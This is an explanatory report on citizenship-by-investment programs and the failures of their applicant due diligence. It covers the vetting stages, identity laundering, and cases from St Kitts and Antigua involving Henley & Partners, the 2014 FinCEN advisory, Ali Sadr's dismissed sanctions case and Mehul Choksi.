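# Citizenship-by-Investment Programs and Failures of Applicant Due Diligence

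## How citizenship is sold and how buyers are checked

Citizenship by investment (CBI) is the grant of citizenship mainly or only in return for a payment or investment, with little or no prior residence. The buyer legally becomes a citizen and can immediately apply for an ordinary passport, which the press calls a "golden passport". The best-known programs are in five Caribbean states: Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia. Turkey's program is the largest. *The Misuse of Citizenship and Residence by Investment* (Surak 2024) estimates that around 50,000 people a year gain citizenship through CBI worldwide. Outside Turkey, few of them move to their new country. They want easier travel, somewhere to go if life at home becomes dangerous, or an advantage in doing business abroad.

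Because passports that ease travel for legitimate buyers are also useful to fraudsters, the Caribbean programs carry out due diligence, checking an applicant's identity, record, reputation and money before granting citizenship. The most detailed official account of these checks is FATF/OECD's *Misuse of Citizenship and Residency by Investment Programmes* (22 November 2023), which draws on answers from 36 jurisdictions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering, and the OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The study's model of the process fits the Caribbean well, but Surak objects that it fits Turkey, Vanuatu and Cambodia badly, since those countries hire no private investigators and have no separate office to assess applications. The Caribbean programs are therefore among the better guarded.

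Residence-by-investment programs sell a residence permit rather than a passport, and the investor often has to rent or buy a home, open a bank account and pay utility bills. Local authorities learn something about the investor in the process, and immigration officers can review the file again at each renewal. Some of these permits are a slower route to citizenship, as FATF/OECD treat them, but Surak estimates that more than 85% of holders have no route to permanent settlement or citizenship.

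The two sources also differ on how broadly they define CBI. FATF/OECD's definition would include a president granting citizenship to a favoured billionaire, as any sovereign state can. Surak reserves the term for formal schemes with a set price and procedure, open to anyone who meets the conditions. The narrower definition is more useful here because a set price and procedure allowed an industry of agents and investigators to develop around the sale.

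St Kitts and Nevis created the first modern program in 1984. Canada began selling residence to investors in 1986 and the United States in 1990, and several European Union countries started or enlarged programs after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Surak cautions that 1984 is the date of a legal provision, and that the business as it now exists developed later, as governments and private firms worked out a standard procedure. Prime Minister Terrance Drew said on 13 November 2026 that St Kitts and Nevis would wind down its program, citing EU visa rules, according to The Rio Times' *St Kitts to Wind Down Citizenship Sales* (2026).

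St Kitts and Nevis's rulebook, the *Saint Christopher and Nevis Citizenship by Substantial Investment Regulations, 2024*, still gives the clearest view of an ordinary Caribbean application (Saint Christopher is the formal name of St Kitts). The details below come from these regulations and follow the three stages in the FATF/OECD study: before filing, processing, and after the decision.

### Before filing

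A buyer's first contact is likely to be a marketing agent, a firm that recruits customers in countries with many possible buyers. Surak conservatively estimates that around 5,000 such firms operated in China alone up to 2018. Most work far from the country whose passport they sell, and FATF/OECD found that many operate with little oversight. A firm may have permission to sell one program but advertise others without it. Unauthorised sellers are also a main channel for "discount" investments that are not genuine.

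Other intermediaries may also be involved, such as concierge firms, which arrange schools, houses and companies along with the passport. FATF/OECD describe agents who gave up their official status and became concierge firms after regulators began to scrutinize them. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB) has published a draft treaty for the five Caribbean countries that sell citizenship, the *Agreement Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority (EC CIRA)* (2025). It would require "promoters", including brand ambassadors and influencers, to have a licence.

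Only an authorised agent, a licensed firm through which applicants must file, can submit an application. The St. Kitts and Nevis Citizenship Unit tells buyers in *Ensuring professionalism and reliability in every application* that it accepts nothing from them directly. The agent must be a locally incorporated company, a lawyer or a chartered accountant, and must have a policy against money laundering. It gathers the birth certificates, notarised copies and proof of funds (usually from the client's bank or accountant), and should turn away people who plainly do not qualify. It can read a client's papers and question the client, but it has no police records to check the answers against.

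It also has a reason not to ask. If the family takes the cheapest route, a donation to the treasury, the payments under the 2024 regulations look like this:

| Who pays | Who receives | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family | Investment unit | US$25,000 for due diligence on the three members aged 16 or over, and US$1,000 for processing | By the time of filing; not refundable |
| The family | Treasury | US$250,000 | Within 90 days of approval in principle |
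| Investment unit | Authorised agent | US$50,000 | Within 30 days of confirming the donation |
| Authorised agent | Investment unit | US$5,000 | Every year, to keep its status |
| Marketing agent | Investment unit | US$20,000 | Every year, to keep its status |

The donation is above the US$200,000 minimum that the Caribbean programs have agreed on. The unit's *How to Obtain St. Kitts and Nevis Citizenship* still listed the same donation and due diligence fees in 2026. The agent's own charges to the family and a marketing agent's commissions are extra, and the regulations mention both but don't set the amount of either.

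The family pays US$26,000 whatever the minister decides, and US$250,000 if the minister approves the application. The agent is supposed to be the first to screen applicants, yet the state pays it US$50,000 only if the application succeeds. That is five times the fee for all the checks on the main applicant. FATF/OECD report similar pressures in other programs, where commission encourages local agents to sub-contract recruiting to third parties around the world, and some agents must bring in a minimum number of applications a year or lose their status.

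### Processing

The file then goes to the investment unit, the government office that runs the program and processes its applications. The same unit may also supervise the agents, market the program and appoint the private investigators. According to a FATF/OECD study, an advantage of this arrangement is that it concentrates expertise and makes one chain of command accountable for mistakes. The disadvantage is that the officials who vet buyers work for an office that needs to sell citizenship. Passport sales in Dominica equaled a third of gross domestic product in 2016, according to the same study.

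The St Kitts regulations bar anyone who has a criminal record, is under criminal investigation, is bankrupt, or has been refused citizenship by another country. They also bar anyone denied a visa by a country that St Kitts citizens can enter without one, unless that country later granted the visa. This rule protects visa-free travel, since a country that sold passports to people Britain had just turned down would soon lose its visa-free access to Britain.

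For everyone aged sixteen or over, the unit must then obtain checks from the state's financial intelligence unit, its Continuing International Due Diligence Unit, a regional vetting centre, and at least one international due diligence firm.

**The due diligence firm** is a private company that investigates applicants and reports to the investment unit. The unit commissions the work when the file arrives, so the firm's fee, unlike the agent's, does not depend on approval. Investigators search the press in several languages, as well as company and professional registers. They also conduct interviews and try to verify what the applicant owns. They examine both the source of funds (where the money for this payment came from) and the source of wealth (how the applicant became rich). FATF/OECD point out that investigators have no access to police files or to the reports that banks send to financial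 intelligence units. They may therefore find no trace of a crime that no newspaper has covered and no court has heard. The firm does not decide the application. Program governments told FATF/OECD that its job is to present findings and stay neutral on whether to grant citizenship.

The quality of the findings depends on the firm, and no regulator oversaw such firms when FATF/OECD wrote. They suggested occasionally ordering duplicate reports on the same person and comparing them. Large investigators have a conflict of interest to manage because they also work for very rich private clients who may later apply for citizenship. Surak worries more about small firms, because a boutique that depends on a single government's contract is easier to bribe or pressure than a multinational with a reputation to protect elsewhere.

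**The financial intelligence unit** is the state body that receives and analyses banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Its analysts can search those reports, ask counterparts abroad, and in some countries run names through police and Interpol databases. Private due diligence firms lack access to this information. But a factory owner who has never banked in the Caribbean will not appear in a Caribbean unit's own archive, and a foreign unit will have something useful only if a bank there became suspicious and reported it. The law in some countries also forbids agencies to share such information for CBI purposes.

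The police hold criminal records and may know of open investigations. The St Kitts regulations do not include them among the four compulsory checkers, so their information has to come through the other bodies or in a certificate that the applicant supplies. Such a certificate covers only the country that issued it, and programs differ in which countries they ask about. Surak found that Turkey requires one only from the applicant's place of residence over the previous twelve months. Criminal records are also poor evidence about applicants with powerful friends at home, which is one reason the FATF and OECD want investigators to read the local press too.

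**The Joint Regional Communications Centre (JRCC)** is the vetting centre of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the regional bloc. Governments set it up for the 2007 Cricket World Cup. Its main work is screening the details of about 40 million air and sea passengers a year, according to *The Joint Regional Communications Centre (JRCC)* by CARICOM IMPACS, the bloc's crime and security agency. The centre also checks the names of CBI applicants against regional and international databases, including Interpol's, and receives applications from all five programs through a central portal, according to the Caribbean news site WiredJA. IMPACS staff told the Guyana Chronicle, in *IMPACS do conduct due diligence on applicants for CIP*, that they had also brought in a standard form and a review committee.

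Pooling makes sense for very small countries, but FATF/OECD note that the shared systems are unlikely to hold anything useful on an applicant who has no history with any of the participating states. A search then gives the same result for a careful criminal as for an honest stranger. The centre also depends on governments to send it the files. The journalist Linda Straker reported that Keith Mitchell, then prime minister of Grenada, was to lead an inquiry into whether every program was doing so. An applicant whom one island has rejected can also try the next. The five states agreed to stop this, but at first they shared rejected applicants' names bilaterally while they planned an instant system at the JRCC, according to ECCB's *Third US Caribbean Roundtable on Citizenship by Investment Advances Implementation*.

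The main applicant must attend an interview, in person or by video, with staff of the unit or a due diligence firm. A good interviewer can catch an applicant who claims to own a factory but does not know what it makes. It is harder to detect a false story when the applicant has prepared it well and sounds truthful.

A technical committee of three (the unit's chief executive, a senior colleague and a civil servant assigned by the minister) then recommends an answer, and the minister for national security decides. The agent should hear within 120 to 180 days of the unit acknowledging the file whether the application has been refused, delayed or approved in principle. The main payment falls due only after approval in principle. The unit's *Applying for the St. Kitts and Nevis Citizenship Programme* also sets out this order for buyers.

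The bank that sends the buyer's money has its own legal duty to know its customer, and the bank that receives it can see which account it came from. Either can refuse the transfer or report it. Neither can easily trace money that moved earlier through informal brokers outside the banking system, because the record is then incomplete. A bank that merely runs a government's account may also not investigate the buyer in any depth. Even a legitimate payment proves little about how the buyer got the rest of their wealth. FATF/OECD warn that a criminal can pay for the passport with legally obtained money and then use the passport to move the rest, so they want programs to examine source of wealth as well. The ground for refusal in the St Kitts regulations mentions only insufficient proof of the funds for the investment.

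Lawyers, agents, private investigators, two state offices, a regional centre and at least one bank all handle the same family, but each can assume that another has done the difficult checks. This happened with Britain's investor visa, a residence program that has since closed. Until 2016, according to Surak, the Home Office assumed that banks had vetted applicants when they opened accounts, while the banks took a visa approval to mean that the Home Office had vetted them. People in the trade knew that neither carried out an effective background check.

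Even diligent checkers may all miss the same applicant. If four checkers each miss half of all bad applicants, and their misses are unrelated, only one bad applicant in sixteen will get past all four. But if all four start with the same name and nationality, and the damaging material is under a different name, they will all miss it, and adding more checks of the same kind will help little.

### After the decision

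Once the donation clears, the unit can issue a certificate of registration and the family can get passports. The state then has very little hold on them. A residence program can check investors again when they renew a permit or apply for citizenship. A CBI program has already granted citizenship, which needs no renewal, often to someone who will never live in the country. Nearly all the safeguards therefore come before the grant. Some people buy the passport first and commit the crime later, and better vetting cannot catch them because there is nothing to discover when they are checked.

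Governments could keep checking investors after they become citizens. Some pass every investor's name to their financial intelligence unit, which compares it with new reports from banks. Due diligence firms also sell ongoing alerts, but these are mostly automated searches of news, sanctions lists and court records, and are less thorough than the original investigation. FATF/OECD found that many countries with investor programs did not consider it their job to monitor their new citizens.

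Revoking citizenship is also slow. St Kitts can revoke it over false information in the application, and other states have broader grounds, such as serious crime or a threat to national security. Even then, the holder may keep the passport. One government told FATF/OECD that it had failed to recover most of the passports it had revoked. Border officers at an international airport can usually identify a revoked passport, but a bank or company-formation agent abroad may be unable to, so the holder can still use it there as proof of identity.

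St Kitts and Nevis has begun an unusual check of people who are already citizens. In January 2026 the government's information service announced that the program would collect biometric data such as fingerprints from applicants (SKNIS, *Saint Kitts and Nevis Announces Residency and Biometric Reforms*, 2026). According to a later circular from the law firm Daniel Brantley (2026), the requirement also applies to existing holders. People who bought their passports before 14 April 2026 must enrol again, and from 1 August 2027 only biometric passports will be valid for travel. "Otherwise, their passport no longer functions," Prime Minister Drew said (quoted in Abel, *Chinese Economic Citizens Put St. Kitts and Nevis' CBI Programme Under Renewed*, 2026). Fingerprints link a passport to one person and can expose someone who holds two identities, but they don't show where the person's money came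 from. Because the penalty concerns travel, it may not trouble a holder who uses the passport mainly to open accounts.

### Identity laundering

Identity laundering is the use of a new, genuine document with a different nationality or name so that searches miss the holder's record. For example, a compliance officer at a bank searches for the name and nationality on the customer's new passport, finds nothing because nobody has connected the old record to that passport, and opens the account.

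FATF/OECD describe a case from Cyprus, which closed its program in 2020. A suspect obtained Cypriot citizenship in his real name, then changed the name by swearing an affidavit before a court. He received a new passport and used it to open bank accounts, register companies and buy property. In a longer version of this scheme, which involves several countries, a person uses the passport from a weak program as the identity document in an application to a stricter one. Even without a name change, an undisclosed second nationality makes it harder to tell whether two records describe the same person.

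Surak thinks the official study makes it sound too easy to hide one's identity with a purchased passport. All the countries with active programs print the holder's place of birth in the passport, so an alert officer can see that a St Kitts citizen was born in Tehran or Fujian. Most name changes have ordinary reasons, such as marriage or a new way of spelling Russian names in Roman letters. The Caribbean programs no longer let applicants change names during the process, and they require proof of a legal change in the home country before printing a new one. Surak also describes entering the United Arab Emirates on a British passport after an earlier visit on an American one, and the border system immediately matched the two using biometrics.

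These points are good ones about borders but are weaker when applied to banks, some of which accept little more than a passport and a utility bill. The birthplace printed in a passport helps only if someone reads it and asks for the earlier passport. As Surak acknowledges, no study has established what share of investor citizens had criminal backgrounds when they applied or later used their new citizenship for crime, so neither side can settle the matter with numbers.

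A laundered identity belongs to the applicant, but an applicant may also be acting for someone else. A hidden principal is the person, organisation, state or AI for whom a visible applicant or account holder acts without saying so. The human who applies, signs and travels is called the proxy. Because the hidden principal's name appears nowhere on the form, every search covers only the proxy, whose record may be clean.

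## St Kitts and Nevis: Iranian buyers and a US warning

The St Kitts program had almost no buyers for two decades after 1984. In 2005 the country reportedly sold six passports. In 2006 the government signed a five-year contract with Henley & Partners, a firm that sells what it calls "citizenship planning". Henley relaunched the program and ran it until August 2013. Much of the public detail about those years comes from *Conflicts Of Interest And Controversial Clients*, by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Its reporters obtained internal emails, contracts and company documents.

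Under the contract, Henley received US$20,000 for each approved applicant. The agents' payments in the 2024 regulations also depended on approval. The contract gave Henley the exclusive right to market citizenship by donation. Donations started at US$250,000 and went to the Sugar Industry Diversification Foundation (SIDF), a new fund for moving the economy away from sugar. Henley also charged its clients between US$35,000 and US$70,000 each, and the contract exempted these fees from tax. Denzil Douglas, the prime minister who brought the firm in, told OCCRP that the fees partly reflected Henley's marketing costs.

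Sales got a large boost in 2009, when St Kitts signed a visa-free travel agreement with the European Union. News reports put the total at almost 12,500 passports by December 2015. Dwyer Astaphan, a former minister, thought the program might have produced as many as 50,000 over fifteen years, including those for family members, a number roughly equal to the native population. By 2013 the SIDF's revenues were an estimated 12 percent of gross domestic product.

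OCCRP found conflicts of interest in how the fund used this money. From 2012 Henley's chairman, Christian Kälin, sat on the board of ASW Capital, a Swiss company belonging to Patrick Liotard-Vogt, an heir to the Nestlé fortune. Kälin introduced Liotard-Vogt to the SIDF, which bought nearly US$1.2 million of ASW shares and had written them off by 2014. Liotard-Vogt was also applying for St Kitts citizenship through Henley, and Kälin wrote a letter in support, vouching that the family's wealth was "clean". Nobody has shown otherwise, but Kälin was a poor choice of referee on source of wealth because he was Liotard-Vogt's business partner and chaired the firm handling the application.

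The fund's largest private investment was Kittitian Hill, an unfinished resort. Henley had lent the resort's holding company US$250,000 and discussed buying a majority of it. Henley also earned a 6 percent commission on each property its clients bought at the resort. By 2011 the SIDF owned 90 percent of the company. Timothy Harris, who succeeded Douglas as prime minister in 2015, later put the fund's exposure at over US$28 million. Henley told OCCRP that it had no influence over the SIDF's investment in ASW and that neither it nor Kälin benefited from any conflict of interest. Liotard-Vogt said that the SIDF had never collected its ASW shares. OCCRP wrote that it was unclear how far Henley or Kälin was responsible for the fund's failure.

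### Henley's clients

The same leaked files named some of the buyers. OCCRP's *Politicians, Crooks and Fraudsters* (2022) profiles eleven Henley clients, nine of whom applied to St Kitts. Several were included mainly because they were rich and politically connected, which justifies closer checks but is not evidence of wrongdoing. In three of the other cases, problems arose at different points in the process.

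Sudheer Sriram, a scrap metal trader, applied in 2011, two years after Indian authorities had accused him of masterminding a US$250 million fraud. According to the internal documents, Henley knew of the accusation and filed the application anyway, with a letter citing three legal opinions that called it "unfounded". The St Kitts authorities refused the application, and Henley stopped representing him. Sriram appealed, and in December 2012 the authorities approved the application for reasons that have not become public. Interpol issued a red notice for him the following year, and Indian police reportedly arrested him in 2018. It is unclear how his case ended. Henley said it had no record of dealing with him.

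In early 2011, Russian media reported a police fraud inquiry into Sergei Yuschenko, a Russian retail executive. St Kitts approved his application in September 2012. Two months later his agent, Henley, reported him to regulators in Jersey because he refused to supply more documents and wanted his money back. OlawaSeun Ogunbambo, a Nigerian oil businessman, won approval in December 2011, apparently with nothing on record against him. Nigerian authorities arrested him in 2012 over an alleged fuel subsidy fraud. Judges twice refused him bail, partly because he held several passports. He eventually got out and did not appear for trial.

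Henley said that the ratio of bad applicants to good ones was "very low" and that the government was responsible for due diligence. Douglas said that reputable international firms had checked every application. OCCRP chose these clients because their backgrounds looked bad, so the list cannot show how common such people were among the thousands who bought citizenship. But the cases of Sriram and Yuschenko show that damaging information was available before approval and didn't prevent it.

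### The advisory of May 2014

Nine months after Henley's contract ended, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) publicly warned banks about the program. In the two-page warning, *Passports Obtained Through St. Kitts and Nevis Citizenship-by-Investment Program* (2014), FinCEN wrote that "illicit actors" were buying St Kitts citizenship to "mask their identity and geographic background" and so evade sanctions or commit other financial crimes. As its only example, FinCEN said it believed that several Iranians on the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) had obtained passports through the program.

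FinCEN conceded that many countries ran similar programs, but it singled out St Kitts for "lax controls" over who could become a citizen. In 2013 the St Kitts government had announced that it was suspending all Iranians from the program, but FinCEN believed that Iranians were still getting passports. It did not say how. Officials may have ignored the ban, finished processing old applications, or accepted Iranians who applied under another nationality they already held.

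Iranian buyers worried the Treasury more than most because US sanctions cover dealings with Iran as a country. Banks need a name to identify a sanctioned person, but they can also use a customer's nationality, birthplace and address to find a link to Iran. A St Kitts passport lets an Iranian customer present a different nationality, and an address in Dubai can hide another link.

FinCEN therefore told banks that if they worried a customer was using a St Kitts passport to hide their identity, they could ask for a different government document or use other means to form a reasonable belief about who the customer was and where they came from. If a bank decided to file a suspicious activity report on someone who had bought such a passport, FinCEN asked it to write "SKN Passport" (for St Kitts and Nevis) in the report, which made the reports easy to collect later. FinCEN also reminded banks of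 their duty to block customers on the OFAC list, and added that it did not intend to disturb normal banking relations with the country.

The advisory carries weight as an official judgement, but FinCEN published no names, no count of passports and no evidence that an outsider could check. Most of its accusations begin with "FinCEN believes".

### Canada's visas and the missing birthplaces

In November 2014 Canada ended visa-free entry for St Kitts citizens over concerns about "the issuance of passports and identity management practices", as quoted by OCCRP. The American and Canadian measures led St Kitts to recall passports issued between 2010 and 2014 that omitted the holder's place of birth or did not note a change of name.

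These were serious omissions. An alert officer cannot read "Tehran" in a St Kitts passport that lists no birthplace, so Surak's reply to fears about identity laundering fails for these passports. A bank also could not know to search under a former name if the passport did not show that the holder had one.

Douglas and Henley blame each other for the missing birthplaces. Douglas told OCCRP that Henley had advised removing them and had assured the cabinet that this was "an important convenience" for applicants. Henley called that false and said it had repeatedly advised the government against the change. They agree that the government made the decision. The recall and the later ban on changing names during an application dealt with the documents, but the people who had held the defective ones remained citizens and could use the replacements.

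### Ali Sadr and Pilatus Bank

The best-documented Iranian buyer is Ali Sadr Hashemi Nejad, whom the American courts call Sadr and the Maltese press calls Hasheminejad. His father, Mohammad Sadr, is an Iranian banker whose family controls Stratus Group, a construction, banking and oil conglomerate. Sadr moved to the United States in 2000 and won asylum there in 2004 after telling the authorities that Iranian officials had tortured him. According to prosecutors' filings cited in MaltaToday's *The Hasheminejad enigma*, immigration officials revoked his asylum in 2010 because his lawyer had submitted a misleading translation of his affidavit. Sadr had already bought St Kitts citizenship in 2009 for US$250,000. OCCRP found his application, his father's and his sister's in Henley's files.

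Sadr told the jury at his later trial that the passport was his "Plan B" once he had to leave the United States, and that he chose St Kitts because it was fast, according to MaltaToday's *Pilatus owner tells court he needed ‘Plan B’ when US revoked asylum*. The prosecution said he wanted to hide his Iranian nationality. The dates don't quite fit his account, since he got the citizenship a year before the revocation, though he may have seen it coming. The two motives could both be true, since even an honest Iranian businessman has good reasons to want a second passport, including that banks will treat him less like an Iranian.

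#### What he showed to whom

The criminal case grew out of a housing project in Venezuela. A Stratus company had contracted with a subsidiary of PDVSA, the Venezuelan state oil company, to build about 7,000 homes for roughly US$475 million. Sadr testified that the first payments, in euros, went through an Iranian state bank and were held up for months. The company was later paid in dollars. Dollar transfers between foreign banks usually pass through correspondent banks in the United States, which are large banks that handle international payments for other banks, and American prosecutors based their case on this.

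The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives the fullest prosecution account in *Iranian National Convicted For Scheme To Evade U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2020). It alleges that in 2010 Sadr and a co-conspirator used St Kitts passports and an address in the United Arab Emirates to set up two companies, Clarity Trade and Finance in Switzerland and Stratus International Contracting in Turkey. Between April 2011 and November 2013, PDVSA sent about US$115 million in roughly fifteen payments to the two companies' accounts at a Swiss bank. Most of the money then went to another company, which Sadr and his father had incorporated in St Kitts in 2009.

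On this account, Sadr presented his St Kitts passport to the people who registered companies in Switzerland and Turkey. At trial, the prosecutor Michael Krouse told the jury that Sadr had also used the new passport to open bank accounts, so that financial institutions "would not see the word Iran anywhere", according to MaltaToday's *Pilatus banker’s defence*. Prosecutors also showed the jury four St Kitts passports, all Sadr's.

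Even if the prosecutors were right about everything, the passport would not have been enough by itself. They also accused Sadr of lying to banks about who owned the companies, altering payment vouchers, backdating contracts and having employees take down web pages. Even so, defence lawyers told the court that J.P. Morgan had rejected one payment from the Turkish company because it allegedly involved an Iranian institution. In June 2011 Commerzbank alerted OFAC to a payment "since Stratus may be an Iranian Company", according to MaltaToday. Commerzbank's clue was the company's name, which the Sadrs had kept. An OFAC enforcement officer testified that he knew of no investigation into the payments.

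Without a ban on Iranians, better vetting in 2009 probably would not have kept Sadr out. The alleged scheme began after he became a citizen, and nothing in the prosecution's account suggests that he had a criminal record when he applied.

#### Charge, verdict and dismissal

Prosecutors announced Sadr's arrest in March 2018 and charged him with six counts covering sanctions evasion, bank fraud, money laundering and conspiracy. His lawyers argued that a private company had built real homes and been paid for them. They also argued that no money went to or through Iran, and that neither the family nor its companies had ties to the Iranian government or appeared on the OFAC list. Sadr testified that he had thought the sanctions did not cover private businessmen working outside Iran. On 16 March 2020 the jury convicted him on five counts and acquitted him of conspiracy to commit money laundering.

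The conviction lasted four months. During the trial, prosecutors admitted that they had not given the defence a document that helped Sadr, although the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* required them to. Judge Alison Nathan (2020), in *United States of America v. Ali Sadr Hashemi Nejad*, wrote that government lawyers had then tried to conceal the late disclosure and misled the court about it. One prosecutor had suggested to another in a chat message that they "bury it in some other documents", according to an article by Sadr's lawyers at Steptoe (2020). More evidence surfaced after the verdict, including that OFAC had decided not to act against Sadr and that a Venezuelan finance official had told prosecutors that lawyers approved the transactions.

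Much of the case rested on emails that the Manhattan District Attorney's office had obtained with warrants for state offences. After the trial, the government admitted that, contrary to what it had told the court, the FBI had directed searches of those emails for federal crimes. The government conceded there was a substantial risk that the judge would have excluded essential evidence if she had known.

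On 5 June 2020 the US Attorney, Geoffrey Berman (2020), asked the court to drop the charges. He cited the disclosure failures, the possible loss of evidence and the resources that further litigation would take, and concluded that continuing "would not be in the interests of justice". NPR (2020) reported that the prosecutors' office maintained that nobody had acted in bad faith. On 17 July Nathan granted Sadr a new trial, threw out the verdict and dismissed the indictment with prejudice, so prosecutors can never bring those charges again. She wrote that there "was never a judgment of conviction in this case".

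Sadr therefore has no conviction in this case. OCCRP and his lawyers say he was "exonerated", which goes a little further than the judge's words. In a later opinion, *United States v. Nejad* (S.D.N.Y. 2021), Nathan blamed "repeated failures to disclose exculpatory evidence and misuse of search-warrant returns". The prosecution's account of the passports remains an allegation that no court will now test. It is a fair illustration of how someone could use a bought nationality to set up companies, but not a proven case of sanctions evasion.

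#### The bank in Malta

While the Venezuelan payments were coming in, Sadr founded Pilatus Bank in Malta. In a bail letter, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2018) claimed that he had used 1 million Swiss francs and €8 million from the housing project to set up and capitalise the bank. The claim was later dropped with the rest of the case.

In *Points to be made (1)*, the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia (2017) wrote that a Maltese bank would politely refuse to open an account for an Iranian with a St Kitts passport, yet the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had given one a licence to open a bank. She said that Pilatus applied in late 2013 and had its licence by January 2014. The MFSA said in its *Public statement by the Malta Financial Services Authority* that it examined the application for many months and commissioned an outside intelligence report.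 It is unclear from either account which passport Sadr gave the regulator. If an outside firm did look into him, his Iranian background would have been hard to miss, and any failure by the regulator would have had little to do with a disguised nationality.

After the indictment, the regulator (MFSA, 2018) recommended that the European Central Bank withdraw the bank's licence, partly because MFSA no longer considered Sadr a suitable beneficial owner (the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company). The ECB withdrew the licence that year, and an EU court rejected the bank's challenge in 2022.

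The American dismissal removed one of the reasons for closing Pilatus, but Malta made its own findings. Its anti-money-laundering unit fined the bank €4.9 million for "serious and systemic failure" to follow the rules, according to The Shift's *Pilatus Bank owner remains off the hook* (2025). A magistrate's inquiry that ended in December 2020 recommended charging Sadr and other foreign directors with money laundering. Prosecutors charged the bank and its former anti-money-laundering officer in 2021. They put off charging Sadr after he brought an arbitration claim against Malta through a Hong Kong company. He argued that the threat of prosecution was harassment and that closing the bank had violated his rights. In August 2025 the claim was still pending and no Maltese court had tried him. The Maltese findings concern how he ran the bank and what its clients did with it, so they add little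 to the case against the St Kitts passport.

### Reforms and the end of the advisory

Governments in St Kitts spent more than a decade trying to get rid of FinCEN's warning. SKNIS (2016), the government's information service, reported that Harris's administration was working "assiduously" on it and argued that it had already changed the program drastically. Terrance Drew, who became prime minister in 2022, raised the minimum investments, turned the investment unit into a statutory body, strengthened due diligence, backed a regional regulator and brought in the biometric checks. The higher minimums may matter least, because a donation costs the same today as it did in 2014 and a person with tens of millions to hide can easily afford it.

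FinCEN withdrew the advisory on 24 February 2026. Drew called the news a sign that "a significant cloud" had lifted from the program, and the government presented it as recognition of the reforms in SKNIS's *FINCEN RESCINDS 2014 ADVISORY* (2026). FinCEN (2026) gave a different reason: the passports of the foreigners who had prompted the warning had expired, which would have happened without any reform. This leaves open whether those people are still citizens who could apply for new passports. Banks no longer need to write "SKN Passport" in their reports, though FinCEN reminded them to keep checking customers according to risk (Reg Report, *Banks no longer required by FinCEN to ‘give us some SKN’*, 2026).

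Drew's government had also already revoked the citizenship of 13 investors and their dependants in April 2025, according to the trade publication IMI's *St Kitts Revokes 13 Citizenships, Blacklists 2 Well-Known Marketing Agents* (2025). The national security ministry had reviewed 158 applications from clients of two marketing agents and concluded that the investors had paid less than the legal minimum while claiming to have paid in full. Thirty-two then paid the difference and faced no penalty. The 13 who lost their citizenship admitted the shortfall but did nothing to correct it. One investor asked for a hearing, and the other 112 were negotiating settlements.

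These revocations were for underpayment. The government did not accuse the 13 of crimes elsewhere or of hiding their identities, and anyone who paid the balance could remain a citizen. Underpayment is still a due diligence problem, because a unit that does not notice it is unlikely to know much about where the rest of the money came from. The buyers may also have been victims, if a salesman had told them the discount was legal. The government said the agents had given clients "false assurances" of special discounts.

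It permanently blacklisted both agents, Latitude Consultancy and RIF Trust. At the same time, it cancelled an investment agreement with MSR Media, a film and hotel group, for failing to renovate tourist facilities, hire the agreed number of local people and deliver promised films. It also accused the group of running an international campaign to discredit the program with false claims against officials.

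Both agents denied wrongdoing. Latitude's chief executive is Eric Major, who headed Henley when Sriram won his appeal. He told IMI that the unit had given Latitude until 11 April to respond and then published its accusations days before the deadline. He said the firm's reply would have exposed "material inaccuracies and shortcomings" in the investigation. RIF Trust's chief executive, Mimoun Assraoui, said his company would defend itself by the same deadline.

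## Antigua and Dominica: buyers who became fugitives

The 13 people who lost their St Kitts citizenship in 2025 had underpaid for it. Antigua and Dominica have instead had trouble with buyers who apply before anyone has charged them with a crime, pass the checks, and still have the passport when the police come looking. People who commit fraud usually know about it well before their victims do. Until the fraud is discovered, their record is clean, and they have a reason to buy a second citizenship that might help them avoid prison. A buyer who offends only after getting the passport would also have been charged after applying, so a program is fairly judged by what its checkers could have found on the day they decided.

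### Mehul Choksi and Antigua

Mehul Choksi ran the Indian jewellery company Gitanjali Gems. Indian investigators accuse him and his nephew, the diamond dealer Nirav Modi, of conspiring with officials to defraud Punjab National Bank of about US$2 billion. Choksi has not stood trial.

Choksi asked for an Indian police clearance certificate on 23 February 2017, according to The Hindu, and the Mumbai passport office issued it on 16 March. He applied for Antiguan citizenship in May. Antigua's investment unit approved him in August and registered him as a citizen in November, according to its account in The Wire's *Police Clearance Certificate From Indian MEA Facilitated Choksi’s Citizenship, Antigua Claims*. He left India on 4 January 2018 and swore allegiance to Antigua on 15 January. The first case by India's Central Bureau of Investigation came after the oath. NDTV dates it to 29 January, while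 the Bureau gives 15 February in a statement carried by Asian Lite's *CBI seeks to restore Interpol red notice on Choksi* (2023).

When the Indian press found out, the investment unit pointed to the police certificate, arguing that any active warrant would have been in India's criminal records and therefore on the certificate. But the Mumbai police told The Hindu that the database they had searched lists people only once they have been arrested. The certificate could therefore show only that the Mumbai police had no record of arresting Choksi. They had not checked him when he got his Indian passport in 2015 either, because the passport office had marked his fast-track application as needing no police verification.

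The unit also said that none of its checks, which included Interpol, sanctions lists and a private due diligence firm, had turned up "derogatory information". But in the same statement it mentioned two investigations of a Choksi company by India's securities regulator, SEBI, from 2014 and 2017, and a 2016 arrest warrant that was no longer in force. The unit said it had asked about the SEBI cases and received documents from the regulator showing that one was closed and the other lacked evidence. The Quint reported that SEBI denied receiving any request from the unit or sending it anything. The two accounts could both be true if the documents came through Choksi's side, which would mean the unit relied on the applicant for part of its check.

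A Bengaluru investor had also complained to the Indian prime minister's office in July 2016 that Choksi had cheated him of 130 million rupees, but the authorities had not pursued the complaint.

Antigua could not have known about the bank fraud, which the bank disclosed only in February 2018. But the regulatory cases, the old warrant and the investor's complaint already existed in 2017. They were good reasons to look much harder at where his wealth came from, though probably not enough on their own to refuse him. A simple news alert would have revealed the fraud within three months of his registration, but by then it was too late to refuse him.

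### Choksi after the grant

India asked Antigua to extradite Mehul Choksi in August 2018. In June 2019, Prime Minister Gaston Browne said Antigua would revoke Choksi's citizenship and send him back once he had "exhausted all his legal options", according to Scroll.in's *Mehul Choksi will lose citizenship and be extradited to India*.

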